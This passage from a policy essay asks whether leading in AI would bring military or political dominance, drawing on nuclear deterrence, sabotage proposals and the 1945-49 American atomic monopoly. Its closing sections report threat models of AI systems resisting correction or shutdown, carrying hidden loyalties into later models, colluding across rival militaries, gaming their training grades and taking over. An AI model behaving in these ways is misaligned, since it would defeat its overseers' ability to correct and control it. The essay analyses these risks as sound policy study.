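Drones could also threaten nuclear forces by attacking launchers and command posts very quickly. But a country that sent drones to occupy a nuclear-armed rival's cities would still risk nuclear retaliation against its own.

Weapons that nobody has thought of yet are the hardest to assess. Fearon tries to set some limits, arguing that AI can't break the laws of physics, predict a coin toss that a general makes in private, or foresee exactly how a war will unfold. He accepts that deterrence would fail if AI could control the minds of a country's leaders, but considers this fanciful. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less confident that people can work out what a superintelligence could do. They compare this to gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them.

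Slow construction can hurt the defender too. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. Even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. If AI greatly accelerated research, a rival might find a way to counter these weapons before their owner could change them.

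### What rivals could do first

A country that expects to lose its deterrent has good reason to act while the deterrent still works. It could steal the leader's models or sabotage their training. It could also seek allies, especially nuclear-armed ones or those that supply the leader's chips.

The lagging state could also build more missiles and submarines, which requires no advanced AI. Pimpale accepts that this would work for a while, but thinks a leader with much cheaper production could eventually afford to counter each new weapon. He also sees little chance of an arms-control treaty, because the leader would be giving up an advantage and getting little in return.

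The most dangerous response would be a military attack on the leader's data centres. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this would happen. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not stop the project. The United States and China also both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over computing that seems harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI improving explosively.

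The RAND analyst Karl Mueller argues in the Perry World House collection that leaders' beliefs matter more here than AI's actual capabilities. Leaders who mistakenly believe a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage could start a war, even though winning the AI race would not have given the rival that advantage.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could keep any country from seeking a monopoly. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would disable any project that threatened to give a rival control over them.

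A rival state would start with espionage. If it saw a dangerous project, it could secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. It could then openly launch cyberattacks on the power supply or cooling and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that building the data centres underground would not solve the leader's problem. Construction would take three to five times as long as for an ordinary data centre, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still do damage.

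MAIM works only if states can see what their rivals are doing. They can estimate how many chips a country has, but the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, also writing for Perry World House, thinks outward signs are unlikely to show whether the chips serve civilian or military purposes. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report whether a project followed the rules but keep its secrets.

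States must also agree on which projects are dangerous enough to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that this threshold will keep moving. As algorithms and chips improve, developers will be able to make the same advance with fewer or more scattered data centres, so sabotage may delay AI progress but is unlikely to stop it permanently. They also worry that AI will make the leading projects very hard to hack. Missile strikes might then be the only threat rivals have left, which would make nuclear war more likely.

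Another objection is that deterrence ends once someone has a monopoly. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the winner dominates the loser completely, so the loser can't threaten retaliation as a nuclear power can. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, concludes that each side therefore has an incentive to launch an unsafe AI system before the other does.

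Supporters of MAIM can answer that sabotage happens before anyone has a monopoly, so it doesn't depend on retaliation afterwards. This answer works only if the follower notices the project in time and can stop it. A more basic reply, from Fearon's argument, is that the loser would still have its nuclear weapons. The obstacles to a disarming strike are strong reasons to doubt the objection's assumption that AI would make those weapons useless.

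MAIM might also produce constant sabotage instead of restraint. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a game. In the model, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but each country does best by sabotaging the other. Adding "wonder weapons" or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry less stable.

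In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring attacks on the AI industry by making it resilient. A rival would gain little from bombing one data centre if the rest could carry on. This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which requires AI projects to stay vulnerable.

### Why the case for racing may defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but argue that this makes racing towards it extremely dangerous.

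They think superintelligence would be decisive only if it brought a sudden leap in military power and could overcome nuclear deterrence. If the advance were gradual, rivals could keep up or intervene. But if rivals expect a sudden leap, they have to act before it happens, because afterwards they will be at the leader's mercy. Rivals might reasonably prefer a limited attack on chip factories and data centres to waiting, despite the risk that it would escalate.

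Rivals can keep up with the leader if they can steal its research, but security good enough to stop the theft gives them more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a country might race without a serious risk of war, and reject each:

- Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then they wouldn't be racing and the country would have no need to race either.
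- It might keep its progress secret, but the project would need so much electricity, equipment and staff that rivals would probably notice.
- Its rivals might hold off because they expected to win, but that would mean a very close race, with no spare time for safety.

They conclude that governments would prefer mutual restraint to racing, provided they could check that others were holding back too.

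The argument is strong against anyone confident that superintelligence would be decisive. It is weaker against someone who wants a large but limited advantage, since rivals would have less reason to risk nuclear war over that. It also assumes that governments see the danger clearly, which Rendall and colleagues doubt. A commentary for LawAI argues more simply that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race won't rule the world, and if AGI undermines deterrence, it gravely threatens international security whoever wins.

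Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that no level of AI gives a decisive advantage over the level just below it. If they are right, the sudden leap is doubtful. A follower with slightly older AI could still use it to repair software flaws, design decoys and plan where to hide its launchers. The follower would not have to match the leader's AI as long as it kept the leader uncertain of success.

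### Whether the advantage would arrive in time

A lead in AI gives the leader a window to use a new weapon only if the weapon is ready before the follower's defence against it. The lead can be shorter than the time it takes to build the weapon, because the follower also needs time to build the defence.

The table assumes a six-month lead. The other times are invented to show how the comparison works and are measured from the month the leader starts.

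| Situation | Leader's weapon is ready | Follower's countermeasure is ready | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader secretly makes a cyberweapon in 1 month. The follower needs equally good AI, then 1 month to respond. | Month 1 | Month 7 | 6 months |
| The leader takes 36 months to build a tracking network. The follower notices after 12 months and spends 12 making decoys. | Month 36 | Month 24 | None |
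| The network again takes 36 months. The follower needs equally good AI, then 36 months to respond. | Month 36 | Month 42 | 6 months |
| AI-run factories build the network in 6 months. The follower notices after 3 months and spends 12 making decoys. | Month 6 | Month 15 | 9 months |

The leader's plans can still succeed if construction takes a long time. The delay matters most when the follower can see the project and has a cheap countermeasure that requires no advanced AI, as it often does against satellites and interceptors.

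A disarming strike also requires several weapons to work at the same time. If a cyberweapon worked only from month 1 to month 7 and a tracking network only from month 36 to month 42, the leader could never use them together. To strike, it would have to keep finding new cyberweapons until the network was finished.

At today's speed of construction, a lead of a few months is unlikely to give the leader enough time to use a military advantage against a large nuclear power. The leading American developers have usually been less than a year ahead of the best Chinese ones, but Pimpale expects the necessary fall in hardware costs to take until the mid-2030s. Mueller thinks major militaries will need more than a few years to adopt AGI widely once it exists.

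A window becomes much more plausible if AI speeds up factories as well as research and the follower fails to notice or respond in time. The leader would then need only months to build its weapons, while the follower might still need years to replace its submarines. Lalwani, who expects deterrence to survive more gradual progress, says such a fast takeoff "could really change the calculus".

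## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The period when only the United States had atomic bombs is the closest historical test of whether a lead in a revolutionary technology brings dominance. It began with the first atomic test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 and ended when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949. The lead lasted just over 49 months, about seven times the average lag that Epoch AI measured for Chinese AI models between 2023 and 2025. Yet the United States never managed to use this lead to control the Soviet Union, and American planners doubted that the bomb alone would win a war.

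### Few bombs and fewer bombers

For most of the monopoly, the United States had very few bombs. It had two at the end of 1945. In 1993, the government released official figures for 1946 to 1961 (Norris 2013, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*). The table gives the official mid-year count for each year.

| Year | American atomic bombs |
|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
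| 1949 | 170 |
| 1950 | 299 |
| 1951 | 438 |
| 1952 | 841 |
| 1953 | 1,169 |

The early stockpile totals overstate what the United States could have used. The historian David Rosenberg found that in April 1947 the stockpile probably held parts for only seven bombs, none fully assembled. A team of specialists needed about two days to assemble each one. According to Norris, Cochran and Arkin, the first bomb designed for mass production did not enter production until March 1949.

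Bombers that could carry an atomic bomb were scarce too. *Atomic Cowboys*, a student essay that draws on the standard histories, gives a total of only 22 in 1947 (Battle, 2026). Weapons and Warfare reports more than 120 by January 1949. Strategic Air Command (1950), the force responsible for atomic bombing, said in an April 1950 briefing that half of its 512 bombers could carry the weapon.

The crews were not ready either. General Curtis LeMay, who took over the command in October 1948, soon ordered a simulated attack on Dayton, Ohio. By his account, no aircraft completed the mission as planned.

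The main bomber, the B-29, could not fly from the United States to most Soviet targets and back. Planners therefore counted on bases in Britain and Egypt, which required British consent. For some targets, Air Force leaders privately accepted that crews would have to fly one-way missions.

### Plans that outran the stockpile

Few officers knew how many bombs existed, because the civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept the number secret. One early plan, EARSHOT JUNIOR, assumed that the Air Force could drop no more than one bomb a day, or save up eight for a single large attack. The general in charge admitted that much of the plan was guesswork, according to Moody's official history, *Building a Strategic Air Force* (1995).

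In the summer of 1947, Air Force planners calculated that they could cripple Soviet industry by destroying 49 cities with 100 atomic bombs. They expected Soviet defences to stop at least half the bombers, so they would have to send 200 bombs. The United States had 13 at the time.

The next major plan, BROILER, called for 34 bombs on 24 cities, with seven for Moscow alone. The planners assumed that at least 100 bombs would be available in case they had to repeat the attack, but the United States had only about 50 in June 1948.

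The planners also knew little about their targets. By 1947 they had listed more than 5,000, about 4,000 of them industrial sites in the Soviet Union, but much of the information was out of date. The Air Force tried to learn more by interviewing former soldiers who had fought the Soviet Union. According to Battle, the United States had no spies there before 1949.

Meanwhile, the United States had sent most of its wartime army home. By 1947 the Air Force had shrunk from 230 combat groups to 55, of which only two were ready to fight. President Harry Truman kept military spending low, and in 1948 he allowed the armed services about half the $29 billion they asked for. American intelligence officers believed that the Soviet Union still had over 200 divisions and could quickly overrun most of Europe. The Soviet Union could therefore threaten American interests in Europe even without atomic bombs.

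### The Harmon committee's estimate

In October 1948 the Secretary of Defense, James Forrestal, asked for a study of what an atomic offensive would do to the Soviet war effort, including the population's will to fight. Six officers, two from each service, carried out the study under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon and reported in May 1949. They examined a plan to attack 70 cities in about 30 days.

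In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort Resulting from the Strategic Air Offensive*, Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949) concluded that an American atomic offensive would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. It could kill as many as 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million. Soviet aircraft fuel would quickly run short. But the Soviet Union could repair some of the damage, and its armies could still advance rapidly into parts of western Europe and the Middle East.

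The committee did not expect the bombing to make the Soviet Union surrender. It thought the attack would make most Soviet citizens angrier and more united, because it would seem to confirm what their government had told them about the West. This was a reasonable judgement, since the Soviet Union had kept fighting in the Second World War despite losing roughly ten times as many people as the bombing was expected to kill. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, broadly accepted the report but considered its psychological conclusions only informed opinion.

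Even these estimates were optimistic, because the committee assumed that every bomb would reach its target. Forrestal had not asked it to consider the chance that bombers would be shot down. If only half the bombs had arrived, as the 1947 planners expected, and damage had fallen in proportion, Soviet industry would have lost 15 to 20 per cent of its capacity.

The committee still wanted more bombs. It called the weapon the only means of doing serious damage quickly, and thought using it early would save many Allied lives. It believed the bomb would help greatly in a long war, and doubted only that the bomb could make such a war unnecessary.

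The Joint Chiefs wrote the same assumption into OFFTACKLE, the war plan they approved in December 1949. According to the historian David Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, they expected to lose western Europe, bomb the Soviet Union from Britain, and then fight their way back onto the continent, much as the Allies had in 1944.

### How long Americans expected the monopoly to last

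The scientists who ran the wartime research made the best forecast. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant told the Secretary of War that any country with good scientific and technical resources could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years because he believed it lacked good uranium ore and the industrial skill to use it.

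The intelligence agencies' estimates fell somewhere in between. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) put the most probable date of the first Soviet bomb at mid-1953 and the earliest possible date at mid-1950. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb the following month.

American aircraft detected radioactive dust from the test within days, but Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson did not want to believe the evidence. Wolk (2000), in *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*, says that Johnson preferred for a while to think there had been an accident at a Soviet laboratory.

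These errors mattered because a country that expects to stay ahead for eight years has little reason to hurry. Truman cut military spending because he assumed there was time. The Soviet project missed the target its government had set in 1946 by 20 months.

### What the spies and Soviet scientists contributed

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the American bomb as part of a British team, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of its design in 1945. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, independently passed on similar information. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Soviet scientists had ideas for a better design, but the project's leaders wanted the first test to succeed.

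The American government also published an official account of the Manhattan Project in August 1945. It omitted the most sensitive details but showed which methods of making bomb material had worked. As with OpenAI's o1, competitors could learn a lot from knowing that something was possible.

Spies could not supply the uranium, the reactors or the plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel. Uranium was the worst bottleneck. The Soviets used about 100 tons they had found in Germany, then opened mines in eastern Europe and Central Asia. They started their first experimental reactor in December 1946 and their first production reactor in 1948. In 1951 they tested a bomb of their own design, which was lighter than their copy of the American one and about twice as powerful.

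Holloway's 1994 book *Stalin and the Bomb* estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any stolen information. Espionage therefore shortened the American lead by perhaps two or three years. That made a large difference to the balance of forces, because the American stockpile grew from 170 bombs in mid-1949 to 841 in mid-1952. But the monopoly would have ended even with perfect secrecy.

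### What the monopoly bought

The United States first tried to use its position to prevent anyone else from getting the bomb. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work. The authority could punish violators, and no country could veto its own punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first, and the talks failed.

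Each side was asking the other to take the greater risk. Under Baruch's proposal, the Soviet Union would have stopped its project while the Americans still had bombs, and the Americans would have kept their knowledge afterwards. Some American officers doubted that any agreement could work. A 1946 paper for the Joint Chiefs, later published in the State Department's diplomatic record, said that no realistic system of inspection was yet apparent.

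In Europe, the bomb gave Truman little influence over what the Soviet Union did in countries its army already occupied. Communist governments took full control of eastern Europe during the monopoly, including Czechoslovakia in February 1948.

American threats may have made Stalin more stubborn. At a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, US Secretary of State James Byrnes reportedly joked to his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, about pulling an atomic bomb out of his pocket. Holloway says the Americans had hoped the bomb would make the Soviets more willing to compromise. Stalin instead adopted a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness" because he feared any concession would invite more pressure.

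The clearest test of the monopoly came in June 1948, when the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways into the western half of Berlin. Truman sent B-29s to Europe as a warning, but they could not carry atomic bombs. The Western powers kept Berlin supplied by air until the Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949. The monopoly had not prevented the blockade. It may have discouraged Stalin from shooting down the transport planes, but he had other reasons to avoid a war.

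Truman also later claimed that he had forced Stalin to withdraw Soviet troops from northern Iran in 1946 by sending an ultimatum. The troops did leave that year, but government historians found no record of an ultimatum.

The monopoly's most lasting benefit was probably the confidence it gave the United States to protect its allies. Holloway links it to the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949, which committed the United States to defending western Europe. The ability to defend allies was a major gain, but it fell far short of the power to dictate terms.

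### The proposals for preventive war

A country with a temporary monopoly can try to make it permanent by attacking before its rivals catch up. Groves came close to recommending this in January 1946, when he wrote that if Americans were ruthlessly realistic, they would destroy the ability of any country not firmly allied with them to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control.

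The military board that studied the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini in the Pacific made a narrower proposal, that the United States be ready to strike first if an enemy was preparing an atomic attack. The Joint Chiefs thought Truman should consider this change of policy and marked the relevant paragraphs for him, according to *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000).

Several of the boldest proposals came in 1950, after the monopoly had ended. In April, General George Kenney, LeMay's predecessor at Strategic Air Command, urged the Air Force's chief of staff to attack the Soviet Union as soon as possible. He argued, in a letter published by Burr (2007), that this would not be preventive war because a state of war already existed. In August, the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war "to compel cooperation for peace". General Orvil Anderson, who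 ran the Air War College, told an interviewer that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases within a week, and lost his job for it.

Truman rejected preventive war on principle. "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace," he wrote in his memoirs. There were also practical objections. In April 1950 the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, which called for a large military build-up, concluded that an atomic attack would not make the Soviet Union surrender and would leave it able to dominate most of Europe and Asia. It added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

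Anderson's boast was also doubtful. At an Air Force conference that April, commanders worried that they did not know where the main Soviet atomic sites were. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, asked what good it would do to destroy Soviet industry if the Soviet army overran Europe.

The political scientist George Quester wrote a book, *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), about why the United States did not exploit its atomic advantage. The effect of moral restraint is hard to isolate because a preventive war also looked unlikely to work. Truman's record suggests that he would have refused to start one even with better odds of success. Nobody knows whether another president would have refused with 1,000 bombs and good maps of the targets.

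### Whether the bomb restrained Stalin

Winston Churchill claimed in March 1949 that only the American bomb had kept the Soviet Union from taking over western Europe. Few Soviet records were open to historians during the Cold War, so the claim was almost impossible to check.

Holloway, who has used those records, thinks the bomb made Stalin more careful to avoid war but also less willing to compromise. This fits what happened in Berlin, where Stalin put great pressure on the West but stopped short of fighting.

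The Soviet decision about Korea also suggests that the bomb was only one of several influences. On 24 September 1949, less than four weeks after the Soviet test, the Soviet leadership told North Korea not to invade the South. Stalin changed his mind in January 1950. Holloway thinks the communist victory in China mattered more in this decision than the new Soviet bomb, since the Soviet Union had barely enough plutonium for three bombs by the end of 1949.

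Scholars disagree about whether nuclear superiority helps a country force others to do what it wants. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, argue that it doesn't, and criticise the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, who thinks it does. But in their main cases, such as the Cuban missile crisis, the country with superiority faced an opponent that could already retaliate with nuclear weapons or had a nuclear-armed ally, so these cases are weak evidence about a monopoly.

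The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the nuclear balance affected American behaviour. American leaders, he says, acted cautiously around 1950 and 1951, when they felt weak, and more boldly once rearmament had strengthened their position. This suggests that a lead can be useful even if it does not make other countries obey. The size of the arsenal also seems to have mattered more than having the only one, since the United States was much stronger in 1953 than during its monopoly.

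### The shorter lead in thermonuclear weapons

The United States soon got a second chance. In January 1950 Truman announced that the country would develop the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to set off a much larger one. The first full test, on 1 November 1952, released as much energy as 10 million tons of TNT. A device tested in 1954 was more than 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

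The length of this lead depends on what counts as catching up. The Soviet Union tested an intermediate type of hydrogen bomb in August 1953, nine months after the first American test. It tested a fully comparable design in November 1955, which makes the lead about 37 months. But the 1952 American device weighed about 80 tons and was useless as a weapon. The lead was about 20 months if measured from the 1954 American tests, which included designs that aircraft could carry.

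This lead gave the United States even less freedom to act than the first had. By then the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, so it could do terrible damage even without matching the new weapon. Holloway finds that by the mid-1950s the leaders of all the nuclear powers regarded nuclear war as unacceptable and knew that the others did too. Norris judges that the Soviet Union eventually matched every American technical advance of the Cold War, and that the United States could never sustain or exploit its superiority.

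### Which obstacles would apply to AI

The atomic monopoly shows that sole possession of a revolutionary weapon isn't enough for dominance. However, the United States lost its monopoly after four years, just as its arsenal was becoming large, so a lead of eight years might have been decisive. Almost three years after the first test, it had only a quarter of the 200 bombs that its planners had wanted in 1947. If the monopoly had lasted until mid-1953, as the CIA expected, the country might have had hundreds or even more than a thousand, although it might have built fewer without the Soviet test and the Korean War to alarm it.

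Scarcity would limit an AI leader much less. The United States had to make plutonium for every bomb, whereas a developer can copy a finished model onto all its suitable chips almost at once. But if the developer had to build new weapons or factories first, scarcity would limit it as it did the Air Force in 1947.

Poor intelligence might also be less of an obstacle now that AI can search satellite images. But a leader still has to guess how fast its rivals are progressing, and satellite images won't reveal a new training method. American officials misjudged the Soviet project even though they knew how a bomb was made and roughly what it required. An AI leader could likewise overestimate its lead and wait too long to use it.

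AI developers face no close equivalent to the war-weariness of Truman's America, which wanted its soldiers home and its taxes cut. They are raising money and buying chips as fast as they can.

Moral restraint is harder to judge. To use its monopoly, the United States would have had to kill millions of people. A leader in AI might be able to disable a rival's computers or ruin its economy without killing many people directly, and its government might find that easier to justify. If the only route to dominance were a disarming attack on a nuclear power such as China, the moral objection would be as strong as it was in 1950, and the danger of retaliation would be far greater because the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs during the monopoly.

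Other differences weaken the AI leader's position. The Soviets needed four years to catch up even with a detailed description of the bomb, because they still had to build mines, reactors and plants. Followers in AI have usually needed a year or less. They already have data centres, and a stolen model is a finished product rather than a set of instructions.

The American government also owned every bomb and sold none. An AI developer would be in a similar position only if it pulled well ahead of its competitors and kept its best model to itself.

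Of the differences between AI and atomic weapons, recursive self-improvement could most favour the leader. Atomic bombs couldn't help make more or better bombs, so the American stockpile grew only as fast as people could build reactors and factories. If AI speeds up its own development, a lead of months could produce a larger gap than the United States achieved in four years, but the atomic case provides no evidence about whether this would happen.

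Gavin (2019) warns in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy* that good historians pay attention to context and distrust general lessons. That caution is well founded here, because there is only one atomic monopoly to study. The case is strong evidence against assuming that a technological advantage automatically becomes power, but much weaker evidence about how long that would take with AI.

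## Who would hold the advantage: the company, its government or the AI

The American government owned the atomic bomb from the start, but a private company will probably be the first to develop transformative AI. That company might keep the resulting advantage, but its government might take it, or the AI might escape the control of both.

### A company that outgrows the world

In an appendix to his Forethought essay, Davidson calls it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world.

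The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might automate its research before anyone else, pull ahead, and then buy most of the world's AI chips. Better demonstrations would attract more investors, and better algorithms would make each chip worth more to the company than to its rivals. It could also lobby for rules that favoured it, or sabotage competitors. No company has come close so far, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both too well funded for either to easily outbid the other for chips.

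The company would then have to overtake the rest of the world in physical capital before its monopoly ended. Buying the world's existing stock would take 400 years at $1 trillion a year, so the company would have to build robots and factories that built more of themselves. In Davidson's example this capital doubles every month, but he expects it to double every year soon after AGI. At that pace, a company that started with $1 trillion of capital would need to keep its monopoly for almost nine years.

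A company has one advantage over a country. Its managers can refuse any sale that would spread its technology, while a country's businesses compete to make such sales.

Kokotajlo is more confident that a company could succeed, even without its government's help. In his exchange with Davidson, he imagines a company that sells popular products to pay for the raw materials and labour it needs to build a self-sustaining robot economy. Once that economy outproduces the rest of the world, the company no longer needs anyone's money. Davidson objects that suppliers such as ASML could demand a large share of the proceeds and spend it on their own AI. Kokotajlo replies that the company would keep its best AI to itself and sell nothing that could threaten it.

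That reply works only while no competitor sells anything comparable. Davidson accepts that the company would have a massive advantage if it could hold rivals back for years, for example by sabotage. But sabotage would give the company's government a very good reason to intervene.

### What the company depends on

Even a company with far better AI than anyone else would begin by depending on others for several things:

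- **Chips.** The leading developers rely on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines. They also rent much of their computing, sometimes from competitors. Anthropic, for example, is a large customer of Google's.
- **Electricity.** A one-gigawatt data centre uses about as much power as 800,000 American homes, and somebody else can usually cut the supply.
- **Law.** Patents, contracts and bank balances have value only if courts and banks honour them.
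- **Physical protection.** A data centre is large, easy to find and impossible to move. A company can hire guards, but not an army.

The company's own government has some power over all of these, so it could probably stop the company if it acted early enough.

The government might later come to depend on the company instead. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) argues that people will increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI. If AI research accelerates sharply, a company a few months ahead might soon have systems that no other AI could defend against. The police and the military would then have to rely on that company's AI for protection from the same AI. If the company had trained it to obey the chief executive, the AI working for the government would secretly serve him or her. The company could also keep the AI to itself and use it to develop weapons.

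Cotra's scenario requires AI to progress very fast and the government to do nothing in the meantime. One of her readers thought partial or full nationalisation was much more likely. Events in 2026 somewhat support that view, because the American government tried to impose its terms on a leading developer long before AI could threaten the military.

### How a government can take control

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon AI contracts permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. Anthropic's contract did not. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the company insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 24 February Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry.

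Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that the Act's powers vary greatly in strength. The government routinely uses it to put its own orders ahead of other customers' for products that a company already sells. The Act also lets the president force companies to accept contracts, and lets him decide who receives their goods and services, on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. Presidents have seldom used these broader powers, and courts have hardly tested them.

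The government could argue that Claude without Anthropic's contractual restrictions is the same product on different terms, and Rozenshtein thinks the Act's wording arguably favours this view. Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product and the order might violate the company's freedom of speech. The law therefore gives a government a better claim to a finished model than to the work of building the next one, and in a fast race the finished model would soon be out of date.

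According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the threat within days. It instead designated Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain under two laws. In August, a judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation. She also blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with it. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation.

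On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars. Even so, it overtook OpenAI in revenue during 2026, and it was still defending both restrictions in September. The government could punish the company but had not made it drop them. The harshest measures might have worked if a court had not blocked them.

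The Pentagon also had other suppliers. Rozenshtein notes that other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted its terms, at least for unclassified work. A company with no close competitor would have more bargaining power, but its government would have a much stronger reason to seize control of it.

A government can control sales through export law and licensing, and American officials used this control in 2026 to hold up new models. A government could go further and require a licence to train or run the most capable models. It would then decide when a developer could use its lead, without owning any part of the company.

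Some people want outright public ownership. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argues that oligarchs shouldn't control what he considers a weapon of mass destruction. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies that every major technological revolution prompts similar calls for central control. The leading American developers were still privately owned in late 2026.

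### A small group inside the company or the state

A government that takes over the leading AI doesn't necessarily put it under democratic control. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that a handful of people, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a country. The likeliest culprits are the heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order. AI could remove that check in three ways:

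- A leader could replace people with AI that openly obeys him. An army might, for instance, rush out robots trained to follow both the law and the president, without settling which comes first.
- The head of an AI company could make its systems secretly loyal to him. Once AI did the research, he could order each generation of models to build the same loyalty into the next, until the military bought one.
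- A few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning.

A large lead makes it easier for a group to use AI to seize power. Outside auditors would have weaker AI than the company they were inspecting, and a company that had automated its research would employ fewer people who might notice and object. The group might not need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

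Forethought describes AI much more capable than any that existed in 2025, and it doesn't estimate how likely a coup is. It thinks precautions could make the risk very low. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup. Auditors could check models for hidden loyalties.

Cotra suggests requiring developers to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and to sell any model they use internally. A duty to sell would stop one company from having sole access to the best AI. It would also let rivals distil that AI, so a developer that used its best model internally would lose part of its advantage.

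The danger of a coup weakens a common argument for racing, that democracies must develop transformative AI first to protect democracy. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI able to overpower other countries would give the people in charge of it the same advantage over their own country. Racing would also encourage them to work quickly and in secret, leaving legislators and courts with less of the time and information they would need to restrain them.

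### Why an uncontrolled AI would leave the winner with nothing

A developer has power through its AI only while the AI does what the developer wants. Suppose an AI runs a company's research, security and finances, but training has given it a goal that nobody intended. The company still legally owns the most valuable system in the world, but if the AI can prevent anyone from correcting it or shutting it down, the AI decides how to use the system's power.

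Someone who used AI to seize a country could then lose power to the AI. They would have to trust it with the takeover, and would have few people left to restrain it afterwards. Forethought warns that such a coup might last only until the AI took power for itself.

Katzke and Futerman identify a tension in the argument for racing. An AI that could defeat every rival army could also defeat the country that built it, so the systems that offer the greatest prize are also the most dangerous to lose control of. They think loss of control is also more likely with such systems, because a decisive advantage probably requires very rapid progress, which leaves little time to replace safety methods that worked only on weaker models. Their claim about how much harm loss of control could do is almost a matter of logic, but their claim about its likelihood is less certain, because it depends on how fast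 progress is and whether safety research speeds up too.

A rival superpower with its own AI might not provide much protection against misaligned AI. Cotra suggests that if the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate against both governments, even if their goals differed.

### How likely developers are to keep control

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that people would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen is to stop the American military. One of his reasons, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), is that training rewards models for high scores rather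 than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

Christiano puts the risk of a takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. In an interview with Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he gave a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Together these figures imply that such a system, if it appeared, would have roughly a 30 per cent chance of taking over within that year. (The calculation is crude, since he gave the numbers separately and may have had different assumptions in mind.)

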